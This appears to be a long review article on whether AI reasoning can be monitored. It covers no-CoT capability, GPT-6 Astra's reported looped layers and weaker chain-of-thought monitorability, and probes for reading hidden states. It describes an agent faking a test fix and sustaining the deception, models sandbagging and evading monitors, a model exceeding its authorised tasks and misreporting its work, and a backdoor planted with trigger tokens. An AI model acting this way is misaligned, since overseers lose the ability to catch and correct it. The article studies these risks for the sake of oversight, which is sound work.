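The usual way to test this is to tell the model to answer at once, and to cut it off after a few tokens. This mainly prevents the model from writing out intermediate steps. As *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) explains, it does not quite limit the model to one forward pass, because an answer of *m* tokens takes *m* passes. The limit is looser for programming, where answers are long. The paper's experiments allow 256 tokens for a function, which leaves room for intermediate work.

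*Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) estimates no-CoT time horizons for leading models, meaning the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think such measurements are closer to what matters than depth, but hard to interpret. A model that fails may lack the ability, may not try hard when it has to answer immediately, or may even fail on purpose. Training it on similar problems could bring out its full ability, but could also teach it something new.

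Models can now solve a substantial share of some math problems without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems this way, and 51% when it was given filler tokens for extra computation. He et al. tested older and smaller open models on MATH-500 and found that between 13% and 33% of the answers remained correct after the written reasoning was erased. The largest model scored highest without written reasoning, but the reasoning improved scores by about the same amount at every model size.

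They also tested whether a model finds an answer before it writes it. They cut off Qwen3-32B's chains of thought partway through AIME problems and made the model answer immediately. Given the first quarter, half and three quarters of its reasoning, it answered 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems correctly. The answer already appeared in the text it had been given in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases, so the model showed no sign of solving the problems well before it wrote the answers. It could still have held useful partial results that it couldn't immediately turn into an answer.

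Models do much worse when each step depends on the one before. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters an object's starting orientation and a list of rotations, and asked for its final orientation. With four rotations and no chain of thought, every model scored 3% or less, where guessing would give 1.7%. With its full chain of thought, the largest model scored 62%. Insufficient depth does not explain these failures, because the models did just as badly without a chain of thought on two variants of the task that a shallow calculation can solve for lists of any length.

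Without writing anything down, small transformers trained specifically on this kind of problem did far better. They could track about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A large model's poor score today may therefore be weak evidence of what the same architecture could learn with such training. Each doubling of the layers increased the number of steps almost fourfold, so doubling a model's depth could more than double the length of the reasoning it can do without writing it down.

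Large models often fail to combine even two facts without writing out the steps. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) concludes from theory and experiments that a model's depth strictly limits how many steps it can take without writing them down. It also describes LLaMA-2 models that reliably recalled the first fact a question needed but often failed to use it to find the second. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, read the birth years of three people and three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The models then had to give the birth year of one of those other people. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, against 33% for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The other models could not reliably beat guessing.

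Those open models are much smaller than the commercial ones, which can at least sometimes combine two or three recalled facts. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's release, describes GPT-6 Astra as much better than its predecessor at working without a chain of thought. Results from open models may therefore considerably understate what the leading systems can do.

### How much reasoning does deception take?

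*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists the abilities that strategic deception requires. A model must recognise its situation, choose actions for their expected consequences, and represent what someone else believes and how that belief might change. None of these necessarily takes a long chain of reasoning. The agent in the rounding example has to recognise that it can't fix the function, that changing 10.13 to 10.12 will make the test pass, and that the developer will take a passing test as proof that the function is fixed. The last two inferences are so common in ordinary programming that a model may already know them from training, so one forward pass could be enough.

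Sheffield and colleagues accept that models can do some harmful things without much hidden serial reasoning, but some deceptions probably need more. Their examples are starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, behaving well in training in order to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity. A model can consider many strategies in parallel, but it probably has to develop one of them in detail, find its weaknesses and revise it. If the model has a low opaque serial depth, meaning it can do little serial reasoning without writing it down, some of that work has to pass through its text.

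The mathematical support for this argument is weaker than it may appear. The planning result that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite covers the general problem, including its hardest cases. In their paper, He and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a shallow circuit must fail for at least one input from tasks on which it must fail for a fixed share of inputs. On the first kind, a model without a chain of thought could still be right almost every time. Nobody has shown that deceiving a developer is the second kind of task, and a deceptive plan doesn't have to be optimal to work.

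An agent can also spread a long deception over many short decisions. After it changes the test, the false value stays in the file. When the developer later asks for an invoice log, the agent reads 10.12 and only has to decide to match it. When an auditor asks about the log, the agent can make its answer match too. The files store the state of the plan, but no sentence in them reveals a motive. A deception lasting weeks could therefore involve very little hidden reasoning at any one moment. Improvising like this is risky, though, because an early choice may be impossible to defend later, and it won't work for a plan that must succeed the first time.

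Sheffield and colleagues warn that a low-depth model could also acquire skills by training on a high-depth model's outputs, including skills it could not have discovered alone. They worry most that it could learn to hide messages in its chain of thought. They therefore want developers who train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one to disclose it.

Greater depth may also make the remaining text harder to check. The proofs by He and colleagues imply that a grader that reads a chain in a single pass can't verify a step if only long serial work connects it to the previous one. A monitor that writes out its own reasoning could try to fill the gap, but it would have to redo the calculation. A correct reconstruction would show that the step follows, but it wouldn't show why the agent chose to take it.

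OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence of what a model can do in practice without writing out its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". Deliberate underperformance fits that description, because a model that knows the right answer only has to give a different one. But the inference assumes that harder reasoning must still be written out. If a model can take more reasoning steps between tokens, it has less need to hide reasoning in its text, and more tasks count as "lower reasoning" for it.

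## Has a frontier model already moved away from written reasoning?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, still writes out a chain of thought, and monitors still learn a good deal from it. But OpenAI's own tests show that when Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's did. It is harder to establish whether Astra's architecture contributed to this, because most public information about the architecture comes from one news report and some posts by OpenAI staff.

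### The report and the reply

On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers more than once per token. The claim came from an unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

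Other statements come closer to a confirmation. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This implies that Astra uses some looping, but it doesn't reveal how many layers the model has, which ones repeat or how often. Pachocki promised more details later. On 9 September, after the release, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) was still writing about "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Astra very probably loops some of its layers, but outsiders can only infer how much.

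Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, he mainly feared that developers would scale the technique up until nearly all of a model's reasoning was hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, first swore, then told Pachocki that he would be worried even if OpenAI took the technique no further. Kahn found that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending its design.

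Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models. He worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence, according to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026). Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report changes of this kind.

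### Is a loop just more layers?

Scott Alexander examined Pachocki's figure on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He had helped to defend AI 2027, a forecast in which AI systems think in vectors that humans can't monitor, so he had little reason to play down the news. But he concluded that a modest amount of looping resembles adding layers, which developers had done for years without protest. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96. If GPT-4 had 120 (OpenAI never said) and Astra's loops give it the equivalent of 180, then a model with 180 separate layers would raise the same concern.

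In his example, an evil plot takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out. A model with 100 layers has to write down its progress after each tenth of the work, so a monitor can catch the plot. A model that runs its 100 layers ten times before writing anything can finish the plot unobserved, but so can a model with 1,000 separate layers.

Pachocki's figure also fits the ordinary trend. Sheffield and colleagues project that depth will grow by about 22% a year. At that rate, depth would about double over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra (1.22^3.5 ≈ 2.0).

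But GPT-4 is a convenient comparison. Astra's monitorability fell relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, its immediate predecessor, and Pachocki gave no figure for Sol. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, Sol had 80 and Astra's loops gave it the equivalent of 240, Astra would be within a factor of two of GPT-4 but three times as deep as Sol. Pachocki's figure also depends on whether he counted unwritten paths from one token to the next, which become very long in looped designs that share stored results between loops. His phrase "the depth of the computation graph" suggests that he did, which would rule out such a design, but he published no calculation.

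Alexander also considered why OpenAI wouldn't loop the layers a million times. Every loop uses computing power that the model could have used to write more tokens, so at some point another loop helps less than more tokens would. He guessed that OpenAI had settled on two to four loops. Training is the other obstacle, since no human text shows a model how to reason in vectors.

He asked Fable, one of Anthropic's models, to estimate the benefit of doubling the number of layers. Its answer was about 0.25 of a model generation if the added layers were new and 0.03 if they were looped. These are a language model's guesses, but Schwethelm and colleagues also found in their measurements that a repeated layer is worth much less than a new one. These limits give OpenAI reasons not to add many loops today. Those reasons could weaken if someone finds a better way to train looped models, and Shlegeris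 was worried about that possibility.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes nearly thirty pages to monitorability and about one to data and training. Monitorability tests usually compare a monitor that reads only the model's actions with one that reads both the actions and the chain of thought. The tests in the system card add a third monitor, which reads the chain of thought but not the actions.

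In ordinary conditions, Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. *Astra is hard to monitor*, the commentary on the release, reports that the decline was uneven, and that on some tests monitorability stayed almost perfect or closely matched Sol's. Astra also writes fewer reasoning tokens, which gives a monitor less text to read, but when Astra reasoned for long enough, the text still contained the information the monitor needed. The monitor that read only actions did better on Astra than on earlier models. In adversarial tests, monitorability fell further.

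According to the commentary, the losses were concentrated in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. Its author suspects that Astra reveals less where its reasoning could be held against it, but accepts that a simpler explanation contributes, which is that some of these tasks need less written reasoning than others.

The decline also affects how to interpret Astra's good results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol, according to Financial Express. But this part of the card relies on monitoring Astra's chain of thought, according to the commentary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 90, while Astra misbehaves in 90 and the monitor catches 45. Flags would halve although misbehaviour fell by only 10%. The monitors that also read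 actions should limit this effect, but a fall in flags is weaker evidence of better intentions when the model has also become less likely to write its intentions down.

OpenAI warned in the card that if future models showed similar declines, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It said it was looking for ways to reverse the trend, and for alternatives such as monitoring the model's internal states.

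AISI tested how much mathematics Astra could do without a chain of thought (CoT) and estimated its no-CoT time horizon at about 30 minutes of human working time. The commentary's author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general ability. AISI had little time for testing, and it cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside analysis, gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour and a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes, but its benchmark had too few long problems to measure Astra properly. Both estimates suggest a large jump, but neither is precise enough to show how far Astra is above the trend.

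### Controlling the chain of thought

The largest change OpenAI reported was in CoT controllability, which is how often a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI and university researchers introduced a test of this called CoT-Control. It contains more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks, each paired with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, to end each sentence with a given word, or to avoid writing "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

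High scores are bad for oversight because a model that can keep a word out of its reasoning might also be able to keep out a remark that reveals its intent. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that current frontier models in the March study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models generally understood the instructions. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", acknowledged that it had already used the word and then used it four more times. Models controlled their final answers much better, with scores between 37.8% and 69.3%.

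Larger open models scored somewhat higher, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning lowered scores. One small open model's score fell to less than a tenth of its starting value as it trained on mathematics. Telling models that they were being monitored raised scores by up to four percentage points. Prompts found by automated search also raised the score, but the improvement hardly carried over to new kinds of instruction. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, and began publishing the score with its new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which controlled 0.3% of its chains of thought when they were 10,000 characters long.

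Six months later, Astra scored 60.9% on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, a range in which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Short chains are easier to control, so comparing chains of similar length keeps a model from looking more controllable just because it writes less. The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because Astra can fit more work into the same number of tokens, and its 1,000-token chain may belong to a harder problem than Sol's. According to the commentary, the figures therefore understate the difference.

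Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, also showed high controllability, as Astra did. It scored 36.1% in the March study, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's limit of 15.4% covers only models it counted as current. The commentary suggests that Claude models may have had more control because Anthropic accidentally trained on their chains of thought.

OpenAI's test measures whether a model can follow a harmless instruction about the style of its reasoning. Ideally, it would measure whether a model that already has harmful aims can shape its reasoning to hide them. Leaving out the word "chromosome" while still reasoning about genetics is also much easier than leaving out every sign of a plan while developing it.

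### Did the architecture cause the decline?

Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and lead author of the 2025 position paper, wrote that the company believed the drop in monitorability came from "a jump in intelligence". He ruled out architectural changes and direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki had said that monitoring might become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Both had access to evidence that outsiders lack, but they were defending their employer's product.

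The commentary accepts that greater ability explains much of the drop, but argues that something else must have contributed. The decline was larger than past trends implied, and the commentator knows of nobody who predicted it. The March study had found that reinforcement learning made chains less controllable, yet Astra's control increased during its training. Recurrent depth should also let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. The case for a second cause is reasonable, but much of it depends on what the commentator expected, and the most striking figure, AISI's 30 minutes, may be too high.

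Looping would explain some of the results better than others. Extra layers of processing before each token could directly help Astra solve problems without a chain of thought, but it is less obvious how they would help it write in lowercase when told to. Controllability had also begun to rise before Astra, increasing more than ninefold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the reports of recurrence concern Astra. Looping could still affect controllability indirectly, since a model that depends less on its text has more freedom to change it.

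OpenAI published a more systematic answer on 10 November 2026. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines how four parts of a model's development affect its controllability and its capability without a chain of thought. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the models ranged from GPT-5 to Astra.

In **pretraining**, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. The result is called a base model. The better the base model predicted text, the more the finished model could do without a chain of thought.

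Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues do not single out recurrence or Astra in their summary, so architecture remains a possible cause in general, even if its effect in Astra was small.

Reinforcement learning can increase controllability, which seems to contradict the March study. But the study's result came from a small model trained only on mathematics. Leading models are trained on many kinds of tasks, often with detailed instructions, and may learn to follow instructions more generally, including in their reasoning.

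Training on text written by other models can also increase a model's control over its chain of thought. This may be because a model that learns to reason by imitating such text treats its chain of thought more like ordinary output, which models already control fairly well. A related possibility, raised in the commentary, is that training data now contains many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

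Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability measures what a model can do without written reasoning, but a model that can skip written reasoning may still produce it. Controllability measures a model's control over its chain of thought, but Инк reports that in separate tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Astra's 60.9% therefore does not mean that it can hide its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, and it is not evidence of intent to do so. The researchers still conclude from the two measures together that chain-of-thought monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent.

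Earlier OpenAI research, as Инк describes it, found that a small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor, but its long chain takes more computation and makes users wait. A company could therefore also end up with less readable reasoning just by choosing the cheaper way to reach the same score.

### Better prediction, less writing

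The finding about pretraining matters most for the argument over Astra, because it would apply even to a model with no loops. The usual measure of how well a base model predicts text is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ]

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position *i*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*ᵢ over all positions, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

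Getting better at predicting text plausibly improves a model's unwritten reasoning, because people often leave out steps when they write. A web page may contain "23 × 17 = 391" with no working. The model has to find the product within one forward pass to give 391 a high probability. Pretraining rewards the model for doing many such calculations without written steps, and for inferring what a character in a story wants or why a programmer changed a line.

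draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, brought together the evidence for this on 5 December. The post argues that base-model perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought, so lowering perplexity reliably makes models harder to monitor. Architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect. If this is right, a developer could keep its architecture unchanged, never train on the chain of thought and still lose monitorability by building a better base model.

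*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes the log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published for its base models in November. The figures differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improved substantially from GPT-5.3 through GPT-6.2. Most of the progress before GPT-5.3 came from later training and longer written reasoning. This timing is consistent with better perplexity causing the sudden rise in 2026 in what models can do without written reasoning.

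There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. OpenAI admits that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, fears that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Perplexity scores also depend on how text is split into tokens. And it is hard to use a correlation across successive models to separate the effect of better prediction from the effects of everything else that changed with it.

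The perplexity argument also doesn't rule out the architecture as a cause, because looping some layers can itself lower perplexity, as it did in the experiments by Schwethelm and colleagues. If OpenAI's loops made Astra better at predicting text, part of the "jump in intelligence" would have come from the architecture. Separating the effect of the loops from that of lower perplexity would require training a version of Astra without loops to the same perplexity, then comparing what each version could do without written reasoning.

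### What later models and other companies disclose

OpenAI's next models did not settle the question. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems said the model had fallen short in keeping to its authorised tasks and accurately reporting what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors even better in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The main safety findings that thezvi quotes from GPT-6.2 Astra's system card concern behaviour and dangerous capabilities, not whether it repeats its layers. In December, three months after Pachocki promised more details, draganover still described GPT-6 Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

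Even less is public about recurrence at other leading companies. Mynet, citing TechCrunch's account of the original report, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique. This third-hand claim doesn't show that either company has used it. As Alexander remarked, Anthropic could have built a transformer with 180 separate layers without anyone outside knowing. Outsiders can check open models, and Sheffield and colleagues could calculate the depth of Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro because their developers had published the designs.

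Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about monitorability. They looked for four indicators: how natural the chains of thought are, how faithful they are, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much reading the chain helps. None of the companies disclosed all four. Even all four would not show how much unwritten computation the current model's architecture allows or how easily the developer could increase it, because they measure only how well monitoring works on that model.

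Companies have become more open about perplexity. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's test text and tokeniser, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has released perplexity scores too, according to draganover, but only OpenAI has published how its scores relate to what its models can do without a chain of thought. Outsiders can see that Microsoft's base model predicts text about as well as Sol's, but they can't tell whether Microsoft's model loops its layers or how much of its reasoning a model built on it would leave unwritten.

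## Can intent be read from a model's internal states?

Developers can record every hidden state their model computes, even when it writes nothing down, and so can anyone who runs an open model. Using these states as evidence of intent also requires a way to interpret them and a way to check that the interpretation is right. Both are harder than recording the states, because nobody can look up what a model was trying to do.

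### Tools for reading hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. Suppose a developer has 500 runs in which a coding agent changed a test to fool someone and 500 in which it changed a test honestly. She records a hidden state *h* from each run, and training finds weights *w* and a constant *b* for this formula:

*p*(deceptive) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The function σ keeps each token's score between 0 and 1, and training pushes the scores towards 1 for the deceptive runs and towards 0 for the honest ones. A run contains many tokens, so the developer also has to combine their scores, for example by averaging them or by learning which tokens to weight most.

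Probes take little computation to run. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by McKenzie and colleagues that detects high-stakes conversations about as well as language-model monitors do, with up to a million times less computation. But a probe needs labelled examples, and it can learn to detect an incidental feature of them. If most of the deceptive runs involve invoices, for example, the probe may learn to detect invoices rather than deception.

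The logit lens needs no labels. A model normally uses a matrix *W* to score possible next tokens. The logit lens applies *W* to a state that the model would not have turned into a word, such as a continuous thought, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If "edit" and "expected" score highly, the developer has a clue to what the agent is considering. But the method shows only single tokens, and it fails if the model stores information in a form that *W* doesn't pick out.

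A verbalizer is a second model trained to describe the first model's hidden states in sentences. It could produce a description as specific as "expects the developer to trust the passing test", which neither a probe's score nor a list of tokens can express. Its mistakes are harder to notice, since a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost anything.

### What continuous thoughts contain

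Checking whether a model needs a continuous thought is a useful step before decoding it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, did this for small GPT-2 models that reason in vectors using Coconut or CODI. Each model normally had six thoughts per question. They stopped it after zero to five thoughts and compared its answer with the one it gave after all six.

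On the ProntoQA and ProsQA logic puzzles, the models almost never needed any thoughts to reach the same answer. This adds to doubts that Coconut solves these puzzles by searching in its vectors. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the models typically needed between half and two-thirds of their thoughts.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried to decode only the mathematics. They used the logit lens to list the ten highest-scoring tokens at each thought, then searched the lists for a known solution. In the earlier problem about 5 crates of 12 bottles with 7 broken, the search would start from the answer, 53, and look for 60 and 7 at earlier positions, then for 12 and 5 before the 60. Numbers in the question also counted as found.

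When the model had answered correctly, the search found a complete valid solution in 93% of cases for Coconut and 71% for CODI. As a control, the researchers searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length. They found at least one of the five in 7% of cases for Coconut and 2% for CODI, so the lists were not broad enough to contain just any solution. The success rate fell on longer problems. For Coconut, it was 99% on problems with two steps and 38% on those with five, although only 13 problems had five steps.

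These results suggest that the models solve simple problems in roughly the way a person would. But the search depends on an answer key. When the model had answered wrongly, the search found a valid solution in only 36% of cases for Coconut and 24% for CODI, and it could not look for the mistaken reasoning the model had followed. Someone investigating deception has a similar problem, because she doesn't know the plan in advance. A search like this could confirm a plan she already suspected, but not reveal one she hadn't thought of.

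### Detecting the influence of a hint

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tests whether a hidden influence is harder to detect when a model reasons in vectors. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov ran a model on each question with and without an added hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020". They labelled an answer as hint-driven if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different one without it. They used only correct hints, because a monitor could otherwise have caught most cases just by noticing that the model had repeated the hint.

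The experiment used four versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in vectors, one using CODI and the other a variant called SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to turn each vector back into a written step. Some versions didn't follow the hints without training, so the researchers trained all four to do so.

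The measure of each monitor was its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random hint-driven answer than to a random other answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor reaches 1. The best monitor for most tasks and versions was a probe on the hidden states at the answer.

On mathematics problems, a monitor that read the written reasoning could match the probe, because the reasoning often showed signs that the model had used the hint. The answer contradicted the last written calculation in 79% of hint-driven cases, compared with 4% of the others. Common-sense questions produced fewer such signs, since a model can write plausible support for almost any option. The reasoning omitted the chosen option in only 26% of hint-driven cases, compared with 7% of the others.

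On mathematics, translating the vectors with the logit lens closed the gap between the versions that reasoned in vectors and written reasoning. SIM-CoT's decoder didn't help, although its training was meant to make the vectors easier to translate. On common-sense questions, the decoder turned every vector into the same uninformative pattern beginning with "People".

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and the monitor's access to internal states matter more than whether the reasoning is written. This conclusion is weaker for questions unfamiliar to the monitors. The table shows the probe's AUROC on new question sets, with the change from the original set in brackets.

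| Kind of reasoning | New mathematics problems | New questions about social situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
| Written | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| CODI | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

On the social questions, the probe lost far more accuracy with the two vector reasoners than with the others. For SIM-CoT, it performed close to chance and worse than a rule that flagged every answer matching the hint, which scored 0.63. This drop matters because a monitor in real use would constantly encounter unfamiliar tasks.

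The labels in this study are also unusually easy to obtain, because the researchers could remove the hint and run the model again. Nobody can rerun the rounding agent without its intent to deceive. Following a correct hint also isn't deception, so the study shows only that hidden states can reveal what influenced an answer.

### Immoral reasoning planted in a small model

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) came closer to studying intent by training a Coconut model to reason immorally while behaving well. The data came from 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral action. GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning for each scenario. The immoral steps considered deception and other harm, but could still end in the moral action.

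Ramjee then trained GPT-2 to respond to two special tokens in the prompt. An arming token was meant to start immoral reasoning in the vectors, and a release token let that reasoning affect the output.

| Tokens in the prompt | Reasoning in the training data | Moral outputs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

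Ramjee trained probes to tell runs with both tokens from runs with only the release token, which usually behaved differently. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could tell runs with only the arming token from runs with neither, which behaved nearly the same. The probes were right 89.4% of the time using the first of the six continuous thoughts and 58.3% using the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something immoral and then suppressing it, and recommends monitoring the earliest thoughts.

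At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. In both comparisons, the runs the probe should flag contain the arming token and the others don't, so a probe that only detected traces of this token would also pass the test. Those traces would plausibly be strongest in the first thought, which comes soon after the prompt, and then fade. An extra token with no effect on the reasoning would have been a useful control.

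The outputs also do not prove that the vectors contained immoral reasoning. Once Coconut's training had removed the written steps, nothing required the vectors to keep the content of those steps. The model may simply have learned to produce an immoral output when both tokens were present. Ramjee recognises that planted behaviour may differ from misalignment that arises naturally, and that the findings may not hold for larger models.

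Even if the probe does detect immoral reasoning, it would be too inaccurate to use on rare events. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are deceptive and the probe is wrong 10.6% of the time on both deceptive and honest runs. It would catch about 9 of the deceptive runs but also flag about 1,059 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the runs it flagged would be deceptive.

### A diffusion model with readable drafts

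DiffusionGemma, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, is a much larger test case. Like other diffusion models, it refines a whole block of text at once, in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, it passes on the current draft and one vector for each position. Each vector is a weighted mixture of token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on if the vectors count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. So the researchers tested whether DiffusionGemma needed anything in the vectors that people couldn't read.

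At each position, the researchers kept the token probabilities above 3% and replaced the rest with a uniform value that carried no information. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens in responses to 800 prompts from real users. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text. The vectors seem to consist mostly of guesses about the final text.

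This check, which needs no labelled examples, removes the unreadable part of a state and measures how much worse the model performs. But these tests measured the model's skill rather than its honesty. The single bit that separates an honest report from a deceptive one could remain in the tokens that passed the filter.

The drafts can also contain reasoning that the final text leaves out. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to replace any final digit 3 with "Gold". The model often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next numbers and then replaced it. A deceptive agent could in principle draft a plan, act on it and overwrite it, so investigators would need to keep the intermediate drafts.

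On the monitorability tests by Guan and colleagues, monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma wrote its answers in several blocks, one after another, so some of its reasoning still went through finished text. Engels and colleagues also stress that this model's design keeps its vectors close to word embeddings. They warn that future models with other designs, or with much more reinforcement learning, could be far more opaque.

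### Deception probes in ordinary models

Researchers have tested deception probes on larger models that write ordinary text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts that they then applied the probes to new situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests. Logistic regression, the method in the formula above, best distinguished deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. A probe might do this partly by recognising the topic, so a developer also needs to know how well it separates deceptive from honest responses to the same situation.

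One of the probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used no examples of deception. The researchers asked the model "Are you being deceptive?" and compared its hidden states for the answers "Yes" and "No". Their test results led them to use the difference in the opposite direction from the one intuition suggests. A developer with no labelled cases to test the probe on could have read it backwards.

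Role-play is another problem, because a model that plays a liar in a story writes false sentences without trying to make the user believe them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* examines failures on role-play and cases where a probe relies on irrelevant features of its training examples. To remove some of those features, it introduces a probe trained on simple facts about city locations, Spanish words and chemical symbols, with answers that conflict with the model's instructions. These examples should be cleaner, but giving a false chemical symbol is still very different from planning to hide a failed repair.

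Some researchers look for existing signs of deception instead of training a probe to detect it. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and a person or a language model then labels them. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features labelled as deception failed to detect clear cases of strategic lying. Either the automatic labels were poor or the deception was spread over many features. The method did find some clear patterns in an insider-trading test, where the choices were easier to define.

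### Training a model to describe hidden states

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a verbalizer that learns without labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. In each round of training:

1. The researchers record a hidden state *h* from the original model.
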